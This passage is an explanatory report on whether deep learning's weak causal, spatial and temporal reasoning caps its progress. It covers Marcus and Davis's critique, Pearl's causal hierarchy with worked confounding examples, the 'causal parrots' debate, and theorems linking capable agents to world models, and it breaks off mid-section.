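# Does weak reasoning about causes, objects, space and time put a ceiling on machine learning?

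## What is the argument for a ceiling?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data, instead of following rules written by people, as older programs did. Most well-known systems of the past decade, including image recognisers and chatbots, use a family of machine-learning methods called deep learning. Some researchers hold that these methods have a capability ceiling, a level of performance they cannot pass however much data or computing power their builders add. These researchers argue that such systems find statistical patterns, which falls short of reasoning about what causes what, or about objects and how they relate to one another in space and time.

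The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis brought this view to general readers in September 2019 with *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (Marcus and Davis, 2019), published in the New York Times. They urged researchers to stop building systems that merely get better at detecting patterns, and instead build machines that "innately grasp three basic concepts: time, space and causality".

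### How current systems learn

Deep learning uses neural networks, which are large sets of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, explains how they are trained, using handwritten digits as an example. The designers feed in images with the correct labels, and an algorithm called back-propagation adjusts the connections so that each image comes to produce the right label. The network learns a mapping from inputs to outputs.

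A language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "the glass rolled off the table and", the network assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Training slightly adjusts the network's connections to make the word that actually came next more probable, repeating this over a very large body of text. In a second stage, the model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most current models also learn from images, and developers connect them to tools so that they can run a program, read the error message and try again. Little of the second stage existed for language models when Marcus and Davis wrote, and their description of pattern-finding fits the first stage best.

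Causal reasoning means working out what produces what, what an action would change, and what would have happened otherwise. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives the everyday example of a person with a headache, who may ask whether an aspirin would cure it and, afterwards, whether it was the aspirin that did. Relational reasoning means working out how things relate to one another, such as whether one is before, above, inside or part of another. A world model is information inside a system that lets it predict how its surroundings will change. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who chairs the start-up AMI Labs, defined it in a lecture as something that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an imagined action (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*,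 2026). A system with a world model can try out plans before acting on them.

Most of the evidence about these abilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers usually test a language model on many benchmarks, in subjects such as school mathematics, programming and science. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that they treat the results as evidence for or against general intelligence. It also records the AI researcher François Chollet's objection that a benchmark measures skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without the system gaining any general ability to reason.

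### The examples of 2019

Marcus and Davis asked Google, "Did George Washington own a computer?" Answering requires knowing when Washington lived and when the computer was invented, then comparing the dates. None of the first ten results gave the correct answer. The top link led to a news story about a computerised portrait of Martha Washington. Talk to Books, an experimental Google service that answered questions with passages from books, returned twenty passages. Some were about Washington and others were about the invention of computers, but nothing connected the two.

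Marcus and Davis used a cheese grater as their example for space and causality. A young child who sees one for the first time can work out from its shape why the holes have sharp edges, where the cheese drops through and which part to hold. According to them, no AI system of the time could properly do this, although many could have correctly named a grater in a picture.

The third case was a photograph. It is easy to train a network to tell pictures of Siamese cats from pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter. But there is only one Derek Jeter, so a picture with two of him is a fake, while a picture with two Siamese cats is ordinary. Recognizing the fake requires distinguishing a kind from an individual and knowing that one individual cannot be in two places at once.

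These examples are uneven as evidence. The Washington query tested a search engine and a passage finder, which were tools for retrieving documents, and a present-day chatbot answers it easily. The query also no longer works as a test, because the article that posed it is public text of the sort that language models train on. The grater and the two Jeters were illustrations, and Marcus and Davis reported no trial of either. Still, the examples show well what kind of ability is in dispute, because each answer follows from a few background assumptions about time, place and cause that nobody has to teach a child explicitly.

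Marcus had given more of an argument the year before. One of his ten concerns about deep learning was that it has no inherent representation of causality. A network can easily learn that height and vocabulary are correlated in children. It has more trouble representing the reason, which is that children grow taller and learn more words as they get older, and neither causes the other.

He thought the underlying problem was how networks generalise, and returned to experiments he had run in 1997. He trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, where the correct output is the same as the input. He encoded each number in binary, with one unit for 1, one for 2, one for 4 and so on. All the training examples were even numbers. The networks then copied even numbers correctly, including some that were not in the training set, such as 6 and 14. They failed on every odd number, giving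 f(15) = 14, for example. The unit for 1 is always off in an even number, so the networks had never been trained to turn on the matching output. A person shown that 2 gives 2 and 12 gives 12 would guess that 15 gives 15. Adding units and layers to the networks did not help.

Marcus calls the region covered by the examples the training space. He argued that networks do well inside it but have no general way to get beyond it, and he gave this as the main reason to look for other kinds of solution. The experiment is clean, but the networks had three layers and saw only a few numbers. It is unclear how far the result applies to a model trained on a large part of everything people have written, if only because it is hard to say what lies outside such a training space.

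### The premises

Put in order, with M standing for whatever method is under attack, the argument runs:

1. General intelligence needs reasoning about causes and about objects in space and time.
2. Systems trained by M lack that reasoning.
3. More of M will not supply it.

Therefore M has a ceiling, and the ceiling lies below general intelligence.

The newspaper article contains all three claims. On the first, Marcus and Davis wrote that without the concepts of time, space and causality "much of common sense is impossible". Their examples support the second. On the third, they mainly assert that AI needs "to try to do something completely different", and readers have to look to the 1997 experiments or to Pearl for reasons to believe it.

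The conclusion depends on all three premises. Without the first, a system might be hopeless with graters and still become generally intelligent by some route that people do not use. Without the second, there is no gap for the third to describe. Writers most often leave the third unsaid, because a striking failure seems to make the case alone, but a failure today shows only that the system is weak today. In 2018 Marcus used an invented word to illustrate what deep learning could not do. A "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 and under 21. People who hear this definition can say at once whether they have a schmister, and can infer that their parents probably no longer do. Deep learning, he wrote, had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. Chatbots now do this whenever a user types in a definition.

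Scores show the same thing. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, broke general intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each and graded two of OpenAI's models. ("AGI" is the usual abbreviation for artificial general intelligence.)

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about novel problems | 0 | 7 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
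| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| All ten abilities (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

The score for reasoning was zero in 2023 but rose within two years, so it was not a ceiling. The score for memory stayed at zero. This may reflect a real limit or a problem nobody had yet got around to fixing. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so deciding between them requires an argument about the method.

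A defender of the ceiling can fairly reply that GPT-5 was more than GPT-4 with extra data. OpenAI had added a good deal of training by trial and error, so the gain may be due to the new method, with the old method's limits unchanged. Whether this reply works depends on what M includes. If M means only predicting text, premise 3 may well be true, but few leading systems still fit that description. If M means deep learning with any data, any further training and any tools, the conclusion would be important, but premise 3 becomes very hard to establish. Many disputes about whether "scaling" has succeeded arise because the two sides define M differently.

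### Which method, and what is missing from it

Those who argue for a ceiling disagree about both the method and the remedy. Marcus and Davis think the missing concepts have to be built into the machine from the start. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) treats this as a matter of degree. He writes cognition as a function, f(a, r, k, e), of built-in algorithms, built-in forms of representation, built-in knowledge, and experience. A pure blank slate would have no r, no k and as little a as possible. He argues that no working system is like that, and his main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind described as learning from nothing. DeepMind had given it the rules of the game, a procedure for searching through possible moves, and a network layout suited to patterns that recur across the board. Marcus therefore asks how much to build in.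 He proposed ten items, including objects, causality, continuity in space and time, the difference between a kind and its instances, and a capacity for weighing costs and benefits. He later noticed that he had left out time.

In a debate with Marcus in October 2017, LeCun replied that none of the ten needed to be innate. Marcus himself calls it an open empirical question whether artificial general intelligence requires machinery of this kind, which is much more cautious than the tone of the newspaper article. In his *Deep Learning* paper, he proposed keeping deep learning as one tool among many and combining it with symbolic systems, the older kind of AI that works with explicit rules and variables. He also conceded there that with infinite data and infinite computing power "there might be little need for any other technique". The limit he describes therefore comes from the finite supply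 of examples. This is weaker than a strict ceiling, which no amount of data would lift, though it could have the same practical effect for an engineer.

In the strict version of the argument, Pearl holds that systems working from statistics alone "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI", because they cannot answer questions about actions from passive observations, "regardless of how big the data". He says they also need a causal model, a representation of what influences what. His argument doesn't require the model to be innate, and he remarks that children learn the effects of actions by playing with things.

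LeCun accepts neural networks and learning from experience but objects to the data used to train language models. He told an audience at Brown University that systems should learn from video, audio and other noisy data that language-model developers tend to ignore, and he called it "complete BS" that language models will reach human-level intelligence. He and Marcus agree that language models have a ceiling but disagree about nearly everything that would follow from it. A network that learned about objects from video alone would support LeCun's view and count against the claim that such concepts must be innate. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) applies the argument more broadly, to deep neural networks in general, whether they play games, make pictures or write text.

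### Objections to any computer at all

Other critics think the limit lies in computation itself, so better causal reasoning would not remove it. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, Bishop (2021) quotes both Pearl and the Marcus and Davis article, and replies that no computation can understand anything, causal or otherwise. He gives three arguments.

The first argument is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to match incoming Chinese symbols with symbols to send out. A native speaker would accept his answers, but he understands none of the symbols. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a computer does only what the man does.

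The second argument starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. The mathematician Roger Penrose, developing an idea of the philosopher John Lucas, argued that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their insight cannot come from such a system. Critics have attacked this argument ever since it appeared. Bishop does not decide whether it succeeds, and cites the philosopher John Burgess's remark that logicians do not agree on where exactly the fallacy lies.

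The third argument is Bishop's own. Once the inputs are known, a run of a program is a fixed series of states. A digital counter and a rock also pass through series of states, and one can draw up a table that matches either series to the program's. If going through the states were enough to produce sensations, the rock would have them too. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that computation does not produce sensations.

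Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued from the 1960s that a computer could not acquire intelligence because it has no body, childhood or culture. Fjelland grants that neural networks have weakened part of this argument. Dreyfus had stressed skills that experts cannot put into words, and AlphaGo learned such skills in Go. But Fjelland still objects that computers are not in the world. On this view, they cannot handle causes because they cannot intervene, and they cannot understand people because they do not share a life with them.

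Unlike the numbered argument, these arguments apply to every possible M, whether or not the system has a causal model, built-in objects or years of video. The Chinese room argument assumes that the answers are perfect, so no benchmark can test it. The debate about ceilings concerns what machines will be able to do, and a machine could do everything a person does even if Searle and Bishop are right about what goes on inside it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) leaves such objections out of its account of general intelligence because they offer no falsifiable test, and this report sets them aside for the same reason.

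Two claims in these papers can be tested empirically, though. Bishop predicts that without real understanding, machines will keep failing to transfer knowledge from one domain to another. Fjelland says that computers cannot intervene, which is doubtful because programs already steer robots and run experiments on other software. His own test was a conversation with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot. Mitsuku correctly said whose hand one holds in a handshake, but could not explain why it had called the question dumb. Its replies were largely scripted by its author, so its failure is poor evidence about systems that learn.

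### What counts as general intelligence

The ceiling argument depends on defining general intelligence as the ability to learn and perform across the range of tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones. Authors still differ on the exact definition, and the meaning of premise 1 changes with the definition used.

Physical skill is the largest difference. Hendrycks and colleagues, a group that includes Marcus, define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar position, that physical interaction adds to a system's generality but isn't required for it. LeCun's favourite evidence is physical. He points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that drives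 itself everywhere. He allows that next-word prediction does very well at coding and mathematics, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of a talk he gave in Seoul in October. Someone who accepts Hendrycks and colleagues' definition can agree with all of this and still deny that it shows a ceiling on general intelligence. The driving example would then count only to the extent that the difficulty is in judging what other road users will do, and not in handling the car.

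The ten abilities leave out the body but still cover space. They include solving problems by spatial logic, keeping a sense of one's location, and planning a sequence of actions, and one sample question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. A system with no grasp of space therefore cannot score 100%, and these authors reserve the name AGI for that score, so the first premise is partly true by definition on their account.

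*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that when all abilities are weighted equally, a system could fail one completely and still score 90. It proposes requiring that no essential ability be so weak that it rules out real generality. The ceiling argument is strongest under this rule, because a severe weakness in causal or spatial reasoning would keep a model from counting as AGI, whatever else it can do. Where to set the minimum is still a matter of choice.

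Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, sort definitions of general intelligence by whether a system must perform tasks straight away or be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks are all possible ones, all important ones, or those that people can do. They argue that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is weak compared with an ordinary computer program, and they say we think ourselves general because we cannot see what we are unable to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough time, memory or data to do so.

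They prefer to measure ability by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Suppose a model explains the cheese grater perfectly. That shows ability if we judge only what the model can do, but it is weak evidence of quick learning if the training text described thousands of graters. The proper test of learning would be a tool that nobody has written about.

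## Can a system learn causes from observation alone?

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, offers a mathematical defence of premise 3, the claim that more of the same method will not supply the missing reasoning. He bases his case against purely statistical learning on a division of questions into three levels, which he calls the causal hierarchy.

| Level | Activity | Example |
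|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Seeing | How many of the patients who took the drug recovered? |
| 2. Intervention | Doing | How many would recover if everyone took it? |
| 3. Counterfactual | Imagining | This patient took it and died. Would she have lived without it? |

Information at a higher level can answer questions at the lower ones, but not the other way round. A shop can learn from its sales records that people who buy toothpaste often buy floss too, but not what would happen if it doubled its prices, because customers may not react as they did when prices rose in other circumstances. Pearl adds that a system stays at the first level as long as it optimises only some property of the observed data, however clever its training goal.

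### Seeing and doing

The exact definition of the levels uses a structural causal model. The model has background variables, whose values come from outside it, and a probability for each combination of those values. It also has the variables under study, each with an equation that determines its value from some of the others and from the background. The equations have a direction, so "rain makes mud" and "mud makes rain" are different models, even though rain and mud occur together in both.

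An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where X happened to be x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody sets X to x.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use two dice to illustrate the distinction between observing a value and setting it. An observer sees only the sum of the dice and the difference between them. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if someone reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, an intervention written do(sum = 2), the difference is 0 with its usual probability of one in six.

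A counterfactual takes an extra step, because it concerns one particular case. Suppose the equation is y = 2x + u, where u is a background variable, and in this case x was 3 and y was 7. Then u must have been 1. If x had been 5 and u had stayed the same, y would have been 11.

### The same records, opposite advice

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half with a severe form of an illness and half with a mild form. Of the patients with the severe form, 80% took a drug, compared with 20% of those with the mild form.

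| | Took the drug | Recovered | No drug | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

In each row above the totals, patients on the drug did better by ten points. The drug looks harmful in the bottom row, with 58% recovering against 72%, because the severely ill were far more likely to take it and recover less often anyway. Severity is a confounder here because it influences both who takes the drug and who recovers.

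To predict what would happen if everyone took the drug, the hospital has to weight the two groups by their share of all patients, which is half each, and not by their share of the drug-takers:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%

The general formula is P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), where Z is severity and the sum is over its values z. If severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, the formula holds and the hospital should prescribe the drug.

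A second hospital has exactly the same table, but its doctors tossed a coin to decide who would take the drug, and recorded severity a week later. The illness turned severe in 80% of the patients who took the drug and in 20% of the others, because the drug makes it worse. Adjusting for severity would hide this harm. Since the coin affects recovery only through the drug, the unadjusted recovery rates are the ones to expect from giving or withholding it. They are 58% with the drug and 72% without, so this hospital should stop prescribing it.

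The two tables agree in every cell, so no analysis of the tables alone can tell the hospitals apart, even with a million more patients from each. The hospitals differ in how their records came about. Pearl discusses the same arrangement of three variables and notes that the data cannot contradict its causal assumptions, so the answer is only as good as those assumptions. The alternative is an experiment, such as a randomised trial at the first hospital, which would find the 70% and 60% directly.

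Confounding can also make a drug look better than it is. Bareinboim and colleagues constructed an example in which 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. But only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if no one did. The doctors in the example prescribe it for high blood pressure, which occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps those people and harms the rest. A counterfactual calculation shows that the doctors were choosing well, since about 90% of the patients who survived without the drug would have died if they had taken it.

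### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this kind of ambiguity is the normal case. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers structural causal models with finitely many observed variables and no causal loops. In such a model, a higher level collapses to a lower one if every model that matches all its lower-level answers also matches all its higher-level answers. The theorem states that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero.

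"Measure zero" makes precise the usual summary that the levels almost always differ. If someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing one with a collapse would be 0. Such models still exist, just as a dart can land on an exact point that it had probability 0 of hitting.

For every causal model, there is another that produces the same observations but different effects under intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also contains this result. By contrast, experiments are enough to determine every counterfactual in some models, such as one where a coin toss sets X and Y copies X.

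Experimental results usually don't determine what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment. Suppose half the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half the untreated patients. This could happen because the treatment makes no difference to anyone, and half the patients would recover either way while the other half would die either way. It could also happen because half the patients would recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without the treatment in the second.

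People sometimes use the theorem to support broader claims than it proves. It guarantees that some higher-level questions stay open, but not that all of them do. It concerns what information determines, and does not depend on neural networks, training methods or computing power. More computing power therefore cannot lift the restriction, which is not specific to any kind of learner.

The theorem also applies only where nobody adds assumptions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* states, in a footnote to its technical-report version, that the theorem is "not to be understood as a general impossibility result". Much of the research on causal inference examines which assumptions allow a step up the hierarchy. With a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, researchers can often calculate the effect of an intervention from observations,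 as at the first hospital. Sometimes an assumption about the form of the equations is enough to find the direction of an arrow. For example, a researcher who assumes straight-line effects and noise of a certain shape can infer from measurements in many places that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse.

### How much information is missing

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the distance between the levels as the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs all the higher-level answers when given all the lower-level ones. It shows that for some systems of n yes-or-no variables, the observations take only a constant number of bits to describe, while the effects of interventions take a further number that grows as n².

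In his construction, one coin toss sets a root variable, and a first layer of m variables copies it. Each variable in a second layer is 1 if the root and all the first-layer variables linked to it are 1, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the links are, an observer sees all the variables at 0 half the time and all of them at 1 the other half. Setting a first-layer variable to 0 reveals its links, because the second-layer variables linked to it are then always 0, while the others still vary.

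With m = 10 there are 21 variables and 100 possible links, so observation leaves 100 bits of the wiring undetermined. If all wirings are equally likely, a learner that only observes has at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of answering every intervention question correctly, however long it observes. Ten interventions, each repeated often enough to show its full pattern of results, are enough to identify the wiring.

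There is a similar gap between experiments and the third level, counterfactuals. Emadi built systems in which the results of every possible experiment are not enough to answer the counterfactual questions. The number of missing bits grows as n, and in some systems as n².

These are worst cases, and the variables in the first construction are unusual in that they always agree. The gap between observation and intervention shrinks to a constant if one knows the causal graph, the background influences are independent, and every combination of values sometimes occurs. Hidden common causes can prevent this even when the graph is known. Emadi takes his result as one reason why training on prediction alone need not produce competence about interventions. The same numbers suggest that a small amount of outside information could help, since a hundred bits is about what a computer uses to store a dozen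 characters of text.

Ordinary neural networks run into the problem. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink went with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same sort. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the labels based on shape in 26% of cases, the same rate as for labels based on colour alone. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over colour. The researchers also proved that in such situations the worst-case error of any learner restricted to observation cannot fall below a certain level, however much data of the same kind it gets.

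### Does the theorem reach language models?

Fokoué (2026) writes in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that any system trained only on observational data, including nearly all current language models, is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", which means inference about associations. The proof does not support so broad a claim, because it covers only what data on a fixed set of variables determine about those same variables. A language model observes words. Predicting the next word is a Level 1 task about words, but the words may describe Level 2 facts, which concern the effects of interventions, such as what happens when patients are given a drug.

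A model trained only to predict text can learn the sentence "In a randomised trial, 70% of the patients given the drug recovered, against 60% of the rest," which answers the first hospital's question. Training text contains many reports of experiments, so the model can learn the results of interventions that other people carried out. It also contains textbooks, repair manuals and plain statements that one thing causes another. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found direct evidence that language can supply this causal information. They trained an agent on data in which the features that might matter always occurred together, so the examples alone could not show which one did. When the training data also included explanations in ordinary language, the agent could generalise correctly to cases where the features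 no longer occurred together.

A model that learns about causes from text will absorb false claims as well as true ones. Text also lacks experimental results on many causal questions, because nobody has run the experiments.

A system can also get second-level information by acting. A table in the chapter by Bareinboim and colleagues puts learning from fixed data at the first level of the hierarchy and reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, at the second. A language model that tests its own code gets second-level information, since each change it makes is an intervention on the program and the output shows the effect. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained a small language model to choose experiments. It proposed interventions such as do(X2 = 1.3) on a simulated system of five variables, and training favoured the most informative proposals.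 The resulting estimates had a median error of 0.61, compared with 1.99 when a standard statistical method chose the same number of experiments. However, the researchers supplied the causal graph, so the experiments only had to establish how strongly each cause acted.

A system that learns causes by experimenting is limited to the things it can experiment on. Running a million programs can teach a model how software behaves, but not whether a drug works.

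Lampinen and colleagues tested a combination of the two routes, in which a system learns from records how to experiment and then experiments for itself. Each task had five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them. An expert program set each variable in turn and measured what changed, then chose the best intervention for raising a target variable. The agent learned only by imitating records of the expert. In all of these records, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then gave the agent new tasks in which acting on D was the best way to raise E.

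The agent did almost as well as possible, and its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simple rules of thumb or strategies based on correlation. It had learned from passive records how to find causes, but follow-up tests showed that it still had to intervene in the new system to find the causes there, as the theorem requires. The records were full of the expert's interventions, as a library of scientific papers is full of experiments, so they were richer than the data in Pearl's argument.

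The third route is to put the missing assumptions in the prompt. If the prompt says that doctors at the first hospital recorded severity before treatment and chose the treatment on that basis, a model needs only the adjustment formula and some arithmetic. If the prompt describes the coin toss at the second hospital, the model needs only the bottom row of the table. Pearl's design for causal reasoning also takes assumptions as input, along with a question and data. The theorem puts no limit on deduction from assumptions, so whether a given model carries out the derivation reliably has to be tested by experiment.

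Counterfactuals are harder to establish, because no trial can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. A network can still do the calculation if it has the right information. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks on problems like the earlier y = 2x + u, varying the multiplier and the background values from one problem to the next. The networks had to work out the multiplier from examples, calculate u for one particular case, and predict what y would have been for a different x. Several designs succeeded, including a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The training data included the correct counterfactual answers, which no real experiment would supply, and all the equations had a form that lets one calculate u exactly. The experiment is good evidence that the network design is no obstacle, but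 it does not show how a system would get third-level information about the real world.

### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, the best-known reply to this, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept that text contains causal information but deny that repeating it is causal reasoning. They describe text as a "loop hole" in the theorem. The theorem requires causal assumptions from outside the data, but in text those assumptions are part of the data. For example, one can learn that temperature falls with altitude by inferring it from measurements in many places or by reading it in Wikipedia. They hold that only the first can count as understanding.

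Zečević and colleagues formalize this with a "meta structural causal model", whose variables are facts about other causal models. Because altitude affects temperature, people write sentences that reflect this, and the words of a question about mountains become correlated with the words of the right answer. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is relying on correlations of this kind. This would explain why models give good answers on familiar topics and poor ones elsewhere. In an earlier paper, quoted by Lampinen and colleagues, Willig and colleagues concluded that "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess".

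One difficulty is that people also get most of their causal knowledge second-hand. Few readers have measured the temperature on a mountain, and doctors prescribe drugs based on published trials they did not run. Zečević and colleagues count a model as causal with respect to a question if it can supply the right second-level fact, wherever the fact came from. The remaining criticism is that language models cannot derive causal facts that nobody has told them. This is hard to refute with particular correct answers, because a critic can suppose that almost any of them appeared in the training text.

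A useful test therefore needs questions whose answers no text could contain. *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* (Babu Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025) compares causal structures that fit common sense with others that contradict it or make no sense. A model that relies on remembered facts should do worse where those facts are missing or misleading. Another test, based on the two-hospital example, would be to keep the numbers fixed, change the account of how the records arose, and see whether the model's advice changes accordingly. This test would have to leave out real drug names and use a less familiar causal graph, since the three-variable puzzle is a standard textbook example.

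Emadi's systems would make a stricter test. Each has 21 variables and a wiring chosen at random from 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, so a model could not recall the answer from its training data. A model that may only observe must fail, as any person would. Ten interventions, with the full results shown each time, provide all the information needed, so failure after them would point to a weakness in the model's reasoning. If the parrot view is right, models will do badly even with the interventions.

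The results of Lampinen and colleagues already count against the broadest version of the parrot view. Their agent used a causal link that was absent from its training data. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, could apply an experimental strategy to new cases after seeing a few worked examples with explanations. These tasks were small and tidy, with a clear list of things to try. A defender of the parrot view can still say that the systems were repeating a procedure, if not a fact. But a procedure for uncovering new causes is most of what a statistics student learns from a textbook, and if a model can apply one reliably to unfamiliar systems, the fact that it learned the procedure from text is no reason to expect a ceiling.

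## Must a generally capable agent have a model of its world?

Premise 1 is that general intelligence needs reasoning about causes and about objects in space and time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings and reacting to them does not need to store a description of them. Many later systems seemed to support his view. Engineers call a system model-free when they train it to choose good actions directly, without giving it a component that predicts the results of each action. Some model-free systems now handle a wide range of tasks.

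People who disagree with Brooks often cite the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator keeps some system under control, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a house. The usual summary of the theorem is that every good regulator must contain a model of the system it controls. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that the proof shows only that at least one of the best possible regulators always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state also fits that description. If constant heating were best for a house, a heater stuck on would count as a good regulator, though it carries no information about the house.

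Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proved two theorems that support premise 1 better. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Both theorems show that an observer who saw enough of a capable agent's choices could work out how its world behaves. They assume that the agent performs well, but nothing about how it was built or trained.

### Adapting to changed conditions

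The agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, using whatever it can observe. The environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and the reward depends on the decision and on some of these variables. Regret is the best possible average reward minus the agent's average reward.

The conditions then change. Richens and Everitt treat each distribution shift as an intervention, which may fix a variable at some value, move all its values by the same amount, or choose at random among several such changes. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no practice in the new conditions. A doctor is in this position when she moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment and she cannot try out random decisions on them. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases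 produce symptoms.

Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent's regret stays below a bound δ under every shift of this kind, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of the environment. The model covers every variable that affects the payoff, including which variables influence which and with what probabilities. It is exact when regret is zero, but when regret is small its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can calculate good decisions for any of these shifts.

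The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent wins a point for correctly guessing whether a lawn is wet, without seeing it. When someone turns the sprinkler on, the lawn is wet with probability 0.8. An observer who does not know this number sees the agent guess "wet" and learns only that the probability is at least one half. The observer therefore sets up a mixture. With probability q, someone just turns the sprinkler on; otherwise, they also dry the lawn. The lawn is then wet with probability 0.8q. A perfect agent guesses "dry" when q is small and switches to "wet" when 0.8q reaches 0.5, at q = 0.625. The observer sees the switch and calculates the unknown probability as 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

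The observer can repeat this with the sprinkler off, mixing in cases where someone soaks the lawn. If the answer is now 0.3, the sprinkler must affect the lawn. In larger systems, the proof works backwards from the variables that directly affect the payoff to their causes, then to the causes of those causes. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the observer's answers are approximate. Richens and Everitt also ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and recovered causal models from simulated agents' decisions.

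The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not influence the variables that the payoff depends on, which is true of most prediction and diagnosis but not of steering a robot. Richens and Everitt expect that a longer proof could remove this restriction. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn. The result covers "almost all" environments, in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of outcomes but never their average. The most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with shifts in every relevant variable, including those it cannot see. An agent that copes with fewer shifts probably still needs some causal knowledge, but the theorem does not establish how much.

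The theorem and the earlier results on observation together limit what training can achieve. An agent needs the right causal model to cope with shifts, so when the records fit more than one model, as those of the two hospitals did, training on them alone cannot guarantee that it will cope. Richens and Everitt make the same point about their own result, noting that an incentive to learn a causal model is useless when the training data do not determine one.

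### Pursuing new goals

Most people would also expect a general agent to pursue new goals in a familiar environment, and to act many times to achieve each one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this kind of generality.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. At each step the agent sees the current state s and chooses an action a. P is the probability that this action leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

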